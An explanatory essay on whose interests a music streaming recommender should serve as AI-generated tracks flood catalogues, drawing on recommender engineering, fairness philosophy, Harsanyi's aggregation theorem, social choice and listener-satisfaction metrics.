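# Whose interests a music recommender should optimize when generated music is nearly unlimited

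## How music recommenders work and who depends on them

A music recommender is software that decides what a streaming service plays when the listener has not picked a song. It fills personalised playlists, orders the tracks on the home screen and keeps music going after an album ends. Recommended playback makes up a large share of all listening on Yandex Music, a Russian subscription service, according to the company's *Sona Technical Report* (2026). The service's stream for smart speakers starts without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood. Each place in a stream or list is called a slot and holds only one track. The exposure of a track or artist is the number of slots or plays the recommender gives it, often with more weight for higher positions.

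Streaming services pay for music by the play, so choosing which songs to recommend also determines who gets heard and who earns money. For most of streaming's history, people made the recordings that competed for recommendations. Programs such as Suno and Udio now turn written prompts into finished songs, and they add tracks much faster than people add hours of listening. The question of whose interests a recommender should optimize predates these programs, but they make it more urgent.

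### From the catalogue to the next song

A music service with tens of millions of tracks cannot examine each one closely every time somebody presses play, so its software narrows the catalogue in stages. *Gryphon*, a paper by Yandex engineers (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), describes these stages at one large music service. More than 15 candidate generators each propose tracks by their own criteria. One might look for songs similar to a recent favourite, another for new releases by artists the listener follows. Together they supply 10,000 candidates per request. A preliminary model cuts these to 3,000, which a final ranking model then scores.

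The score predicts what the listener will do. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker at YouTube Music that predicts the chance of a click, the time a listener will spend and several other responses. Yandex's model learns from whether the listener pressed "like" on each past play and from the completion ratio, which is the time played divided by the length of the track. Such signals stand in for listener satisfaction, meaning how much a listener values what the service recommended. They are weak evidence of it because people often play music in the background, and a song that plays to the end in an empty room has the same completion ratio as one the listener loved. The software then sorts the candidates by score, applies some further rules (Yandex keeps two songs by the same artist out of a single batch) and plays the songs that rank highest.

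Newer designs combine these stages into one model without changing the logic much. In the system that the *Sona Technical Report* describes, every track has three code numbers, each from a list of 32,000, and tracks that sound alike or share an audience tend to share the first number. The model uses the listener's history to generate the codes most likely to come next, then looks up the tracks with those codes and ranks them. Because the codes are based on the first 90 seconds of audio and on the title, artist and tags, a track without any plays can in principle become a candidate. In a live test on smart speakers, this model beat the old pipeline by 4.5% in active users, 6.3% in listening time and 11.4% in likes. These are all measures of listener behavior, and a service could achieve the same gains while concentrating plays on fewer artists or spreading them over more.

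### Why early exposure brings more exposure

After the song plays, the system records what happened and learns from it. At Yandex, the median delay before a play, skip or like reaches the live model is 45 minutes. YouTube Music trains its ranker continuously on the last four weeks of logs.

Suppose listeners would finish each of two new songs, A and B, half of the time. With no data on either song, the ranker starts from a cautious estimate of 20%, weighted as if it came from 100 earlier plays. In the first week, by chance, A gets 300 slots and B gets 20. Listeners finish A 150 times and B 10 times. The estimate for A is now (150 + 20) / (300 + 100), or 42.5%, and the estimate for B is (10 + 20) / (20 + 100), or 25%. If a song needs an estimate of 40% to be chosen over established songs, A keeps getting plays and its estimate rises towards the true 50%. B gets no more plays, so the ranker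 has no new data with which to correct its estimate, which stays at 25% permanently.

Ranganathan and colleagues describe the same trap in a live ranker, which is far more complicated. Without a record of engagement, the model falls back on lower baseline forecasts, and a new song ranks below better-known alternatives even when the listener already follows the artist. They tried multiplying the scores of recent releases on the YouTube Music homepage. New songs appeared much more often for a few days, but then other parts of the system reacted to the extra songs that nobody clicked, and appearances fell back to their earlier level. Over two weeks, the test found no significant change in how much people engaged with new releases. This short test covered only one page of one service, but it suggests that a platform cannot simply boost exposure early in the pipeline and expect it to last. The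 same loop also lets an unknown song become known on its merits, provided that something gives it the first few hundred slots.

### Listeners, artists, companies and uploaders

Most research on recommenders has looked only at the person who receives the recommendations. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) argue for a wider view in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*. They use music streaming as an example and list the parties involved and what each wants.

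According to that list, listeners want enjoyment, wellbeing and personal development, which includes learning about music. These wants can conflict within one person. Familiar tracks reliably keep people listening, while the benefit of finding a new favourite comes only later, and the *Sona Technical Report* treats this as the central tension of music recommendation. Many listeners also care where their music comes from. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports on a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, conducted by Ipsos for the French streaming service Deezer. In that poll, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music, and 41% wanted to filter it out. About 74% believed they had none in their playlists. Yet among more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The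 two figures come from different groups of people, and one track in a large library may mean little, so the gap is only a rough guide to how often listeners are mistaken.

Artists want income, an audience and recognition, but they do not all want the same audience. *Multiple Stakeholders in Music Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri and Essinger, 2017), a paper with one author at the internet radio company Pandora, gives the example of an artist with an upcoming concert who mainly wants to reach a certain age group in certain places. A songwriter earns money when someone else's recording of the song plays, and may never be recommended as an artist. Exposure is therefore only a proxy for artist welfare, which includes income, audience and control over one's work.

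Most artists reach the service through labels or distributors. Labels usually finance and market recordings in return for rights in them, and they want revenue and a market for the next release. Distributors deliver recordings to the services, often for artists without a label, and typically take a fee or a cut of the royalties. According to the *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) from Luminate, whose data underlie the Billboard charts, independent distributors delivered 96.2% of new recordings in 2025. The distribution arms of Universal, Sony and Warner delivered the other 3.8%, down from 8% a year earlier.

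The platform wants to keep its subscribers and earn more than it spends. Abdollahpouri and Essinger explain that at Pandora in 2017, every song cost the company a royalty, while advertisements, ticket offers and recorded messages from artists brought in money, and all of these competed for the next slot. Pandora would earn nothing by playing only songs, but too many advertisements would drive listeners away. In an explanation of its recommendations last updated in March 2026, Spotify writes that it prioritises listener satisfaction, but that the cost of content, or Spotify's ability to earn money from it, may influence recommendations in some cases. Its Discovery Mode lets an artist or label mark a song as a priority, which makes the algorithms more likely to recommend it. Spotify charges a commission on the song's streams in the parts of the service where the mode is active.

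Uploaders of generated tracks are the newest group that depends on recommenders, and their aims vary the most. A generated track is a recording whose audio an AI model produced entirely or almost entirely. A song that a musician made partly with AI is AI-assisted and raises different questions. Some uploaders want an audience, as other artists do. Xania Monet is an AI persona, an artist profile with a generated identity that represents no real person. In 2025 it reached the top 30 of a Billboard radio chart and reportedly drew a $3 million advance, according to Luminate. Other uploaders post songs in bulk and buy bots to play them, to collect royalties without an audience. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) describes this scheme, which accounted for most plays of fully generated tracks on Deezer in 2025.

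A music service sets aside part of its revenue as a royalty pool, which it usually divides among rights holders in proportion to their plays. When one rights holder gains plays, the others therefore get a slightly smaller share of the pool, even if their own plays hold steady.

### What it means for supply to be unlimited

The supply of music is effectively unlimited when making and delivering one more track costs almost nothing. A generator can produce a track from a prompt in about a minute, without the rehearsals and studio a band needs. Listening time doesn't grow to match, because a person has only so many hours in a day. If the number of tracks grows while total listening hours stay fixed, the average track gets less exposure.

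Total listening time worldwide is not strictly fixed. Luminate counted 5.1 trillion audio streams in 2025, 9.6% more than in 2024, and its *Midyear Report* (2026) puts growth at 9.8% for the first half of 2026, though only 4.8% in the United States. The number of tracks grew faster in 2025, rising about 18%, or 38 million, to 253 million. The average number of plays per track therefore fell by roughly 7%, to about 20,000 a year.

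That average is far from typical. About 120 million recordings, nearly half of the total, had ten plays or fewer in 2025, while about 541,000 recordings with between one million and 50 million plays each accounted for 49.4% of all listening. A new track that nobody hears takes no exposure from other artists, so the flood of new tracks affects them only when a recommender or a bot gives those tracks plays.

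Few services publish a count of generated tracks, so their share of new music is hard to establish. Deezer does publish one, and its detection software flagged about 10,000 fully generated tracks a day in January 2025, or 10% of daily uploads, and about 50,000 a day, or 34%, in November 2025. The Next Web gives shares of 18% for April 2025 and 44% for April 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports an average of about 90,000 a day for June 2026, with a peak share above 50%. The daily count had hardly changed by October 2026, when Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reported nearly 90,000.

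Subtracting the generated tracks from these figures leaves about 90,000 daily uploads to Deezer in January 2025, 97,000 in November and roughly 90,000 in June 2026. The June estimate is rough because it combines a peak share with an average upload count. Still, generated tracks seem to have added to the other music rather than replaced it.

The series covers only Deezer, and its exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Apple Music executives have said that generated music makes up more than a third of uploads to their service. The series also counts uploads, not listening. Fully generated tracks draw only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, which keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations.

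### One ranking for several principals

Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, use the word principal for a party whose interests a system is meant to serve. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) applied the idea to recommenders and broadened it, aiming to fit recommendations to the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. For a music service, the principals are listeners, artists and the platform. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that a system with several principals may perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, yet still be misaligned because it pursues the goals of one group to the detriment of the rest. On his account, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is aligned without also asking for whom it is aligned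 and what is sacrificed as a result.

Some of the conflict between listeners and artists comes from popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than listeners' own tastes warrant. If hits make up 40% of what a listener chooses unprompted but 70% of what the service recommends to them, the excess suggests popularity bias. Feedback of the kind that separated songs A and B can produce this bias. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) names popularity bias as the main reason recommenders often treat suppliers unequally, and traces it to collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the choices of people with similar histories. This technique has little data on tracks that few people have played.

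Provider fairness means fair treatment by a recommender of the people who supply its items, in this case artists. Fair treatment could mean giving every artist equal exposure, or giving each artist exposure in proportion to how much listeners like their music. No ranking can do both unless listeners like all artists equally.

Multi-objective optimization means searching for the best outcome across several goals, often by giving each goal a weight and adding up the results. Suppose listeners would finish a star's song 60% of the time and a newcomer's song 55% of the time. A bonus of 0.05 for newcomers makes the two scores equal, and any larger bonus gives the slot to the newcomer. Whoever sets the bonus decides how many finished plays in every hundred the listeners should give up for a newcomer's exposure.

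Spotify researchers built a system of this sort, *Mostra* (Bugliarello, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022). It attached four yes-or-no labels to each pairing of a listener and a track: whether the listener finished the track or skipped it, whether the artist was new to that listener, whether the artist was emerging, and whether the platform wanted to promote the track. In a sample of 100 million listening sessions, satisfaction fell as the share of unfamiliar artists rose, but it was not correlated with the share of emerging artists or promoted tracks. This is somewhat encouraging for emerging artists, but the logs come from a service that was already choosing songs to please listeners, so they cannot show what would happen if it recommended many more emerging artists.

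Mostra let designers adjust the weight on each goal while the system ran, but it did not determine what the weights should be. Spotify's commitment to prioritise listener satisfaction does not determine them either, because it allows commercial considerations without specifying how much they can count. Listeners, artists and the platform want different things from the same ranking, and no instruction specifies how to weigh their interests. Each slot still goes to a single track, so the ranking applies some set of weights even if nobody chose them.

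## Deciding whose interests count

Someone has to decide whose interests count in a ranking before anyone can set the weights. A claimant is a party whose own gain counts in the system's objective, and not only as a means to someone else's. Suppose a change to the ranking halved the plays of a group of artists and made no difference to any listener, now or later. Artists are claimants if that loss counts against the change, and only suppliers if it doesn't.

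The people who build recommenders currently make most of the decisions about whose interests count. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers think of a change, test it on past data and try it on users, whose clicks and purchases help decide whether it stays. Designers rarely ask users what the system should aim for, and serious work with artists and other suppliers has barely begun. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of practitioners at large technology companies, describes the trade-offs they make between groups as ad hoc and potentially arbitrary.

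Serious arguments support four positions on whose interests should count. A good way to test each position is to apply it to a generated track that listeners enjoy exactly as much as a human recording.

### Only listeners count

On this view, a recommender should serve the listener. Listeners pay for a subscription or sit through advertisements, and services present the results as chosen for them, with labels such as "Recommended for you", which Burke and colleagues cite as a sign of how firmly the field puts the consumer first. If the service picks a song to help the singer, it uses the listener's time for a purpose the listener never agreed to. Similarly, a patient would object if a doctor prescribed a slightly worse drug to keep its maker in business.

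Artists still matter on this view as the source of future music. Suppose a service gives a newcomer 10,000 recommendation slots, and listeners finish 500 fewer songs than they would have with established artists. Those listeners still gain overall if the exposure keeps her recording and her next album leads them to finish more than 500 songs beyond what they would have finished without it. Some of the apparent conflict between listeners and artists is therefore a conflict between listeners' interests now and their interests later, and a service that plans only one quarter ahead would miss the later benefit.

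A generator can produce music without such encouragement. If its tracks satisfy listeners equally well, the listener-only view justifies protecting human artists only as far as future listeners need them, which may be quite a lot. Generators learn from recordings, so a service that gave new human styles too little exposure could leave later generators with older material to imitate, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Listeners may also care who made a song, as Deezer's poll suggested.

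The view that only listeners' interests count is ambiguous when someone enjoys a generated song but would have skipped it if told its origin. If only the experience counts, a service can avoid the listener's objection by hiding the origin. Supporters of this view do better to count what listeners would choose if they knew what they were hearing.

If only listeners' interests count, replacing every working musician with generated music is no loss as long as listeners know about it, don't mind, and have a secure supply of new music. Many people will find that hard to accept, but to turn their reaction into an argument, they have to explain what a service owes musicians and why.

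### Artists have claims of their own

One possible reason to count creators' interests is that their livelihoods are at stake. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, note that social media platforms provide millions of professional creators with an income, which a change in the ranking can cut. But people can lose income without being wronged, as when a bakery's customers prefer the new shop across the road. This reason would also leave out the amateur who earns nothing and wants only to be heard.

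Artists' contribution to the service is a better reason to count their interests. They made the music it sells, and the ranker learned what people like from plays of their songs. However, royalties may already compensate them for this, and if royalties are too low, the obvious remedy is to raise them rather than recommend the artists' songs more often.

The strongest reason to give artists a claim on the ranking itself is that they depend on a gatekeeper to reach listeners. Varasteh and Burke (2026), in *Why didn't more people see it?*, trained three standard recommenders on listening data from the music site Last.fm and on film ratings. They then predicted how many users' top-ten lists each item would reach. A few features, such as an item's popularity and how often it appeared in the histories of similar users, explained 83 to 93% of the variation. On Last.fm, a single feature explained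 60 to 70%. The energy of the audio and the absence of vocals hardly mattered. An artist can change how a song sounds but not how popular it already is. The results therefore suggest that she has little power over a decision that matters greatly to her, though they don't prove that the recommenders were unfair, because popularity partly reflects how much people like a song. Her lack of power supports a claim to even-handed treatment, which is weaker than a claim to any particular number of plays.

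In an influential account, the philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. For an indivisible good, such as a recommendation slot, he recommends a weighted lottery, as Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015) explain in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*. If one artist's claim is twice as strong as another's, she gets a two-thirds chance of the slot. A recommender fills so many slots that it hardly needs a lottery, and could give her about 2,000 of every 3,000. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, applies Broome's idea to AI alignment and defends using randomness in algorithmic decisions. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. The objection is serious for music, because nobody has a scale for comparing ten years of touring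 with one brilliant first single.

Fairness in Broome's sense also doesn't guarantee artists any recommendations. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him accepting that fairness among equal claimants is perfect even if each of them gets nothing. A service that never recommended human artists could therefore be perfectly fair among them. To rule this out, artists need a claim to some recommendations as well as to equal treatment.

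If a listener gains the same from a musician's track as from a generated one, giving any weight to the musician's gain is enough to award her the slot, as long as the uploader of the generated track has a weaker claim or none. The case is harder when listeners prefer the generated track and no longer need her work. None of the three grounds obliges a service to provide any musician with a permanent audience. Her livelihood is a reason to help her find other work, which a government can do as well as a streaming service. Her contribution is a reason to pay her for as long as a generator draws on her recordings, even after her own plays have stopped. Her dependence is a reason to give her a proper chance to reach an audience, but if she has had that chance and listeners preferred something else, it gives her no further claim to slots.

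### The platform may pursue its own interest

On one view, a streaming company may rank songs however it likes within its contracts and the law, much as a bookshop chooses what to put in its window. The company pays for the software and takes the risk of failure, while its subscribers and suppliers agreed to their contracts and can leave. A further, practical argument, which Abdollahpouri and Essinger make about Pandora, is that a service that earns nothing cannot continue.

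The practical argument justifies only part of this freedom. It requires the ranking to bring in enough money to keep the service running, which limits the other goals. It gives no reason to count each further dollar of profit alongside a listener's enjoyment or a musician's income. To justify that, the company has to rely on consent. Burke and colleagues write that platforms are often reluctant to discuss the interests they serve besides the consumer's, and may discourage suppliers from learning how the ranking works in case they game it. The fear of gaming is reasonable, but an artist cannot consent to terms that the company keeps from her. Contracts and laws also rule out only some rankings, so the company still has to choose among the rest.

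When listeners enjoy a generated track and a human one equally, the company's costs can determine which one the recommender plays. Under an ordinary royalty pool, the company pays out the same share of revenue whichever track plays. Playing the generated track saves money only if it sits outside the pool or earns a lower rate, for instance because the company owns it. A recommender that optimized only for listeners would have no basis for choosing between the two, so even a small weight on profit would make it pick the cheaper generated track over the musician's every time.

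### The public has a stake in culture

Music also benefits people who didn't choose to play it. For example, it can help fill a concert venue or let children grow up hearing songs in their own language. An individual listener has little reason to sacrifice enjoyment for benefits that go mostly to others, so a ranking based only on each listener's satisfaction will probably produce too few of these benefits.

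*Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a musical tradition might die out. Recommenders reinforce familiar music, so performers in less common genres get little attention and earn little. Fewer musicians then take up those genres, which leaves even less of the music to recommend. Generators can make this worse because their training data over-represents dominant styles. They may, for example, distort ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper relies on unstructured interviews and earlier research and does not measure the decline of any genre, so it does not show how fast or how often this happens.

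Concern for culture is a reason to protect traditions more than individual artists. A faithful generated track in a dying genre might help culture, even though a thousand more human recordings in a dominant style would not. It is harder to settle who may speak for the public. A product team has no mandate to decide on its own which traditions deserve slots. A legislature that set a minimum share for local music after open debate would have better authority. The minimum would also limit the ranking, so nobody would have to decide how many skipped songs a tradition is worth.

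### Whether people who prompt a generator are claimants

The person who uploaded a track might have interests that a recommender should count, though the track itself cannot. Effort is a poor way to decide whether an uploader's interests should count. Some songwriters finish a good song in twenty minutes, and nobody thinks their interests should count less for it, while someone using a generator may spend a week rejecting versions. A service could seldom observe the effort anyway.

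Authorship is a better test of how much a creator's interests should count. If artists have claims because they contributed something, so does a person who writes the words, hums the melody and keeps one version in fifty, because those choices determine much of what listeners hear. Someone who types "calm piano for studying" and uploads every result has a very weak claim, having decided almost nothing. Mehta and colleagues note that generators let people compose without instrumental skill or detailed knowledge of music, and it would be odd for a claim to an audience to depend on musical training.

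Some people who generate songs by prompting a model may pay their rent with the income. If musicians' interests count only because they depend on music for a living, then these people's interests count too, and so do those of bulk uploaders. This is another reason to doubt that livelihood alone should decide whose interests count.

A separate complaint is that generators are trained on other people's recordings. Mehta and colleagues point out that many generators are trained on closed datasets, so their output can mimic a style or composition without credit. If a company trained its generator on recordings without permission, it owes something to the musicians who made them. That is a reason to pay those musicians, perhaps out of the uploaders' earnings, since uploaders also benefit. But whatever the uploader contributed herself still counts, and the complaint would be much weaker if the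 company had licensed the recordings.

A person who prompts a music generator can have interests that count, and her claim is stronger the more of the result she decided. Because the claim belongs to her rather than to her tracks, it doesn't grow when she uploads a thousand more or spreads them over many profiles. Likewise, an AI persona adds no claim beyond those of the people behind it.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

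Once a service has decided whose interests count, it needs a way to combine their gains. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding them up. His argument starts with utilities measured by choices under risk. Say an artist would be just as happy with 2,000 plays for certain as with a coin toss between 10,000 plays and none. If getting no plays has a utility of 0 and getting 10,000 has a utility of 1, then getting 2,000 has a utility of 0.5. The unit and zero point of this scale are arbitrary, so if all her utilities were multiplied by ten, or three were added to each, they would still describe the same preferences.

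Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people and three conditions:

- Each person's ranking of risky prospects follows expected utility theory, which means that it follows the probability-weighted average of utilities.
- The overall ranking of prospects, from better to worse for the group as a whole, follows the same theory.
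- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall value W of an outcome x is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), with every weight above zero.

Greaves writes it as an unweighted sum with a suitable scale for each person, which is equivalent to a weighted sum because stretching a person's scale gives her more weight. For example, we can treat listeners as one person and artists as another. One ranking gives listeners 0.60 and artists 0.30, and a second gives listeners 0.55 and artists 0.45. If listeners have a weight of 1 and artists have a weight of w, the second ranking is better when 0.15w exceeds 0.05, that is, when w is above one third. The theorem supports this form of calculation but does not provide a value for w.

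Each condition is open to doubt. Suppose two artists with equal claims want the same slot. If their utilities and weights are equal, the sum is the same whether the service gives the slot to the first artist or tosses a coin. Yet the coin toss seems fairer, and Broome's theory requires it. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar problem against the second condition in 1967.

The third condition causes problems when people misjudge their chances. A thousand unknown artists may each believe they have one chance in ten of becoming the next star, and so prefer a winner-takes-all ranking to an equal one. If only one can win, a service that followed their unanimous preference would disappoint 999 of them. Greaves cites Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont's reply that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not.

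Amartya Sen and John Weymark object instead that utilities drawn from gambles may not measure wellbeing. The artist who took 2,000 certain plays over a gamble with a higher average may simply dislike risk. Greaves answers that "well-being" never had a precise enough numerical meaning for Harsanyi to have got it wrong. The assumption of a fixed group is a bigger practical problem for a music service, because new uploaders arrive every day and the theorem gives no guidance on whether each should add a term to the sum.

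### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The weights have to convert a listener's enjoyment and an artist's income into a common unit. Kenneth Arrow, the founder of modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Harsanyi disagreed. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asking which friend would enjoy it most. People routinely make such judgments by estimating what someone with the other person's tastes, education and experience would get from the situation, and Harsanyi argues that frequent errors don't make the judgments meaningless.

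A weighted sum only requires comparing people's gains, such as how much more one friend would enjoy the concert than another. To favour the worst-off, as John Rawls proposed for society's institutions, we must compare how well off people already are, such as which friend has the worse life. Unlimited supply makes this second rule hard to use in a recommender. If plays measured how well off people were, a recommender following the rule would keep giving slots to the roughly 120 million recordings that almost nobody hears, and anyone with a music generator could add more such recordings.

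Harsanyi thought cultural enjoyment was the hardest kind to compare between people. He did not enjoy one esoteric form of abstract art, and he thought there might be no way to tell whether its admirers enjoyed it greatly or were deceiving themselves. He was reassured that few decisions depend on such comparisons, but a music recommender makes them constantly. The benefits of money are easier to compare. An extra $50 a month almost certainly matters more to a musician who earns $500 than to one who earns $50,000. Rough judgments like this can rule out extreme weights, but they cannot identify a correct one.

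### Why principals misreport what they want

A recommender cannot observe utilities, so it has to infer them from behaviour. Researchers model a simpler version of this problem as an assistance game, in which an AI system helps one person whose goals it doesn't know at first. The person has every reason to teach it well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to any number of people with different goals, and mentions recommenders as systems that affect many people at once. Each person has a private reward function, which the system estimates from their behaviour. The system acts to maximise some combination of these rewards, such as the sum.

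Averaging people's ratings can give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose three people share a speaker that plays a song more often the higher its average rating. One of them thinks the song deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the others to give it 6 each. Her honest rating would produce an average of 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses these numbers for chatbot responses and adds that exaggerating would not help her if the system used the median, which is 6 either way.

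Few problems are simple enough to settle by taking a median. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to the case where people care mostly about what the system does after it has learned. In that case, any method that does not involve chance and never rewards misreporting must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. They also simulated two people moving around a small grid and computed good strategies for one of them. She did best by acting honestly when the other person's goals overlapped with hers, and by misleading the system when they did not.

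People have less reason to lie when lying means giving up some reward. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) let people's actions bring them a direct reward, separate from anything the system does later. They prove that honesty is always best if people give that direct reward enough weight. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of cases open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when people gave the direct reward as much weight as the outcome.

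This result applies well to listeners. To mislead a recommender, they would have to sit through songs they dislike, and they would gain little because each listener usually gets a separate stream. It applies much less well to artists, who upload songs and wait for plays, so the system has little behaviour from which to infer what they want. Artists can also send false signals, such as misleading genre tags or bought plays, without having to listen to anything. If a service asked artists how badly they needed exposure and gave more to those who reported the greatest need, every artist would have reason to report the highest level.

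### Social choice and artists who rarely instruct the system

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues want it to guide AI alignment, and they would ideally consider the preferences of everyone a system affects. A music recommender affects artists, so their preferences would count even though they seldom give it instructions.

Social choice theory doesn't supply a neutral method. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any rule for combining people's rankings must break at least one of a few reasonable conditions or make one person a dictator. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) consider the most promising way out to be using more information than rankings, including comparisons between people, but that brings back Harsanyi's difficulties. If a service uses rankings alone, the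 choice of method can decide the winner. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each put a different option first.

Near-copies cause more trouble, and generators make them easily. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a common way of training AI on people's choices between two responses ranks options, under ideal conditions, as the Borda count does. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. Suppose 60 of 100 listeners prefer song A to song B, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Someone then uploads B2, a slightly worse version of B. The 60 listeners rank the songs A, B, B2, and the other 40 rank them B, B2, A. B now wins by 140 points to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The rankers at Yandex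 and YouTube Music predict responses to individual songs and don't run a vote of this kind, but a service that trained its ranker on comparisons between songs would have to guard against this effect.

Burke and others have built social choice into working recommenders. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) tests a system in which a software agent represents each fairness concern. Each agent scores how fairly the system has recently treated its group and how well the current user's tastes suit that group, and it ranks the items by its own preferences. In most versions, an agent gets more influence when its group has been treated less fairly and the user's tastes suit it. The system then combines the agents' rankings with the recommender's.

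The researchers tested this on film ratings and small loans, with goals such as making older films a quarter of the films recommended. On the loan data, adding a fixed bonus to the favoured groups' items raised the overall fairness score above 0.9 out of 1 with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda voting tended to improve fairness least. Accuracy fell when the system always chose the worst-treated group's agent and ignored the user's tastes.

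A music service could have one agent for local artists and another for newcomers, but the results for films and loans may not carry over. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) leaves the method out of its experiments because it requires designing and calibrating agents separately for each dataset. Aird and colleagues describe their choice of fairness measures as somewhat arbitrary. They had not yet fully consulted the groups concerned, and the voting rule combined goals researchers had written for those groups.

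Musicians could help write those goals. Ekstrand and colleagues want users and creators to be full co-designers, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample of the people affected or letting them elect representatives. A service that drew the sample from its artist accounts would have to check that each seat went to a different person, because one uploader can hold many accounts. Musicians who have yet to release anything could not take part. Other people would have to represent them, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest might be necessary for small children and animals, whose preferences are hard to find out.

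## Measuring what listeners want

Any rule that gives weight to listeners needs a measure of how well the service treats them. Services mostly base this measure on what listeners do and, less often, on what they say when asked.

### What each signal misses

Completed plays are the most plentiful signal, because every song played is either finished or not. But people often leave background music running, so a ranker that optimizes for completed plays will tend to favour inoffensive songs. A skip is better evidence because the listener has to act, but it shows only that she did not want that song at that moment. She may have heard it that morning, or she may be hosting a party and the song is sad.

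Saving a song is more deliberate still and usually shows enthusiasm. Many people save very little, though, so a ranker that learns from saves learns mostly from keen listeners. It also undervalues music that people enjoy but don't want to collect, such as the piano pieces someone falls asleep to every night.

Return visits and subscription renewals reflect lasting satisfaction more closely, since people who dislike a service eventually stop using it. But a subscriber who hears 1,000 songs in a month makes only one renewal decision, which also depends on the price, the family plan and the years of playlists she would have to move elsewhere. Renewal is therefore very weak evidence about any single song, and it comes too late for a ranker that updates within the hour.

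Ratings are direct statements of opinion, but few people bother to give them, and two people who like a song equally may rate it differently. Ratings can also measure admiration more than use, as when someone gives five stars to an opera she plays once a year. Surveys can cover things that clicks don't show, such as whether a listener regrets how she spent the evening or cares who made a song, but the answers depend on wording, memory and what people like to believe about themselves.

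A service can use quick signals, such as saves, to rank songs and slow ones, such as renewals, to check the result, but a correlation between the two doesn't show that one causes the other. Suppose 95% of listeners who save five songs a month renew, compared with 85% of those who save none. Saving songs may make people stay, or people who love music may do more of both, in which case nudging casual listeners to save songs wouldn't increase renewals. To find out, the service would have to change the recommendations for a random group and wait to see whether more of them renewed than other listeners.

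### More engagement without more satisfaction

Quick signals are most misleading when the benefit of a recommendation comes later. Suppose a listener finishes 80% of familiar songs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. One unfamiliar song in 20 becomes a favourite, and over the next year it gives her ten finished plays that replace skips. An unfamiliar song then yields an average of 0.6 + 10/20, or 1.1 finished plays, compared with 0.8 for a familiar one. A ranker that predicts only whether she will finish the next song would still choose the familiar one.

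In a field experiment at Spotify, engagement rose but the diversity of each person's podcast listening, which may also matter to listeners, fell. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses two weeks of data from spring 2019 on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had not played a podcast on Spotify before. All of them had a shelf of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the home screen. Spotify randomly split them into two groups of similar size. One group got the podcasts that were most popular among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the other group, a neural network chose podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening.

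Personalization raised podcast streams per person by 28.9%, from about eight streams per hundred people to ten. In a later version of their paper, Holtz and colleagues attribute the whole increase to people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. The number of people who played at least one podcast rose by 36%, while those who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

To measure how varied each person's listening was, the researchers used Shannon entropy:

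H = −Σ s ln(s), where s is the share of a person's streams in each podcast category.

Entropy measures how varied a person's listening is. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, a 90/10 split between comedy and news scores 0.33, and an even split scores 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization. Some of that difference could come from new listeners whom personalization drew in, who may have had narrower tastes, but the estimate for people who would have listened either way was almost the same, at 11.3%. Personalization also raised a measure of how much people's listening differed from one another by 6%.

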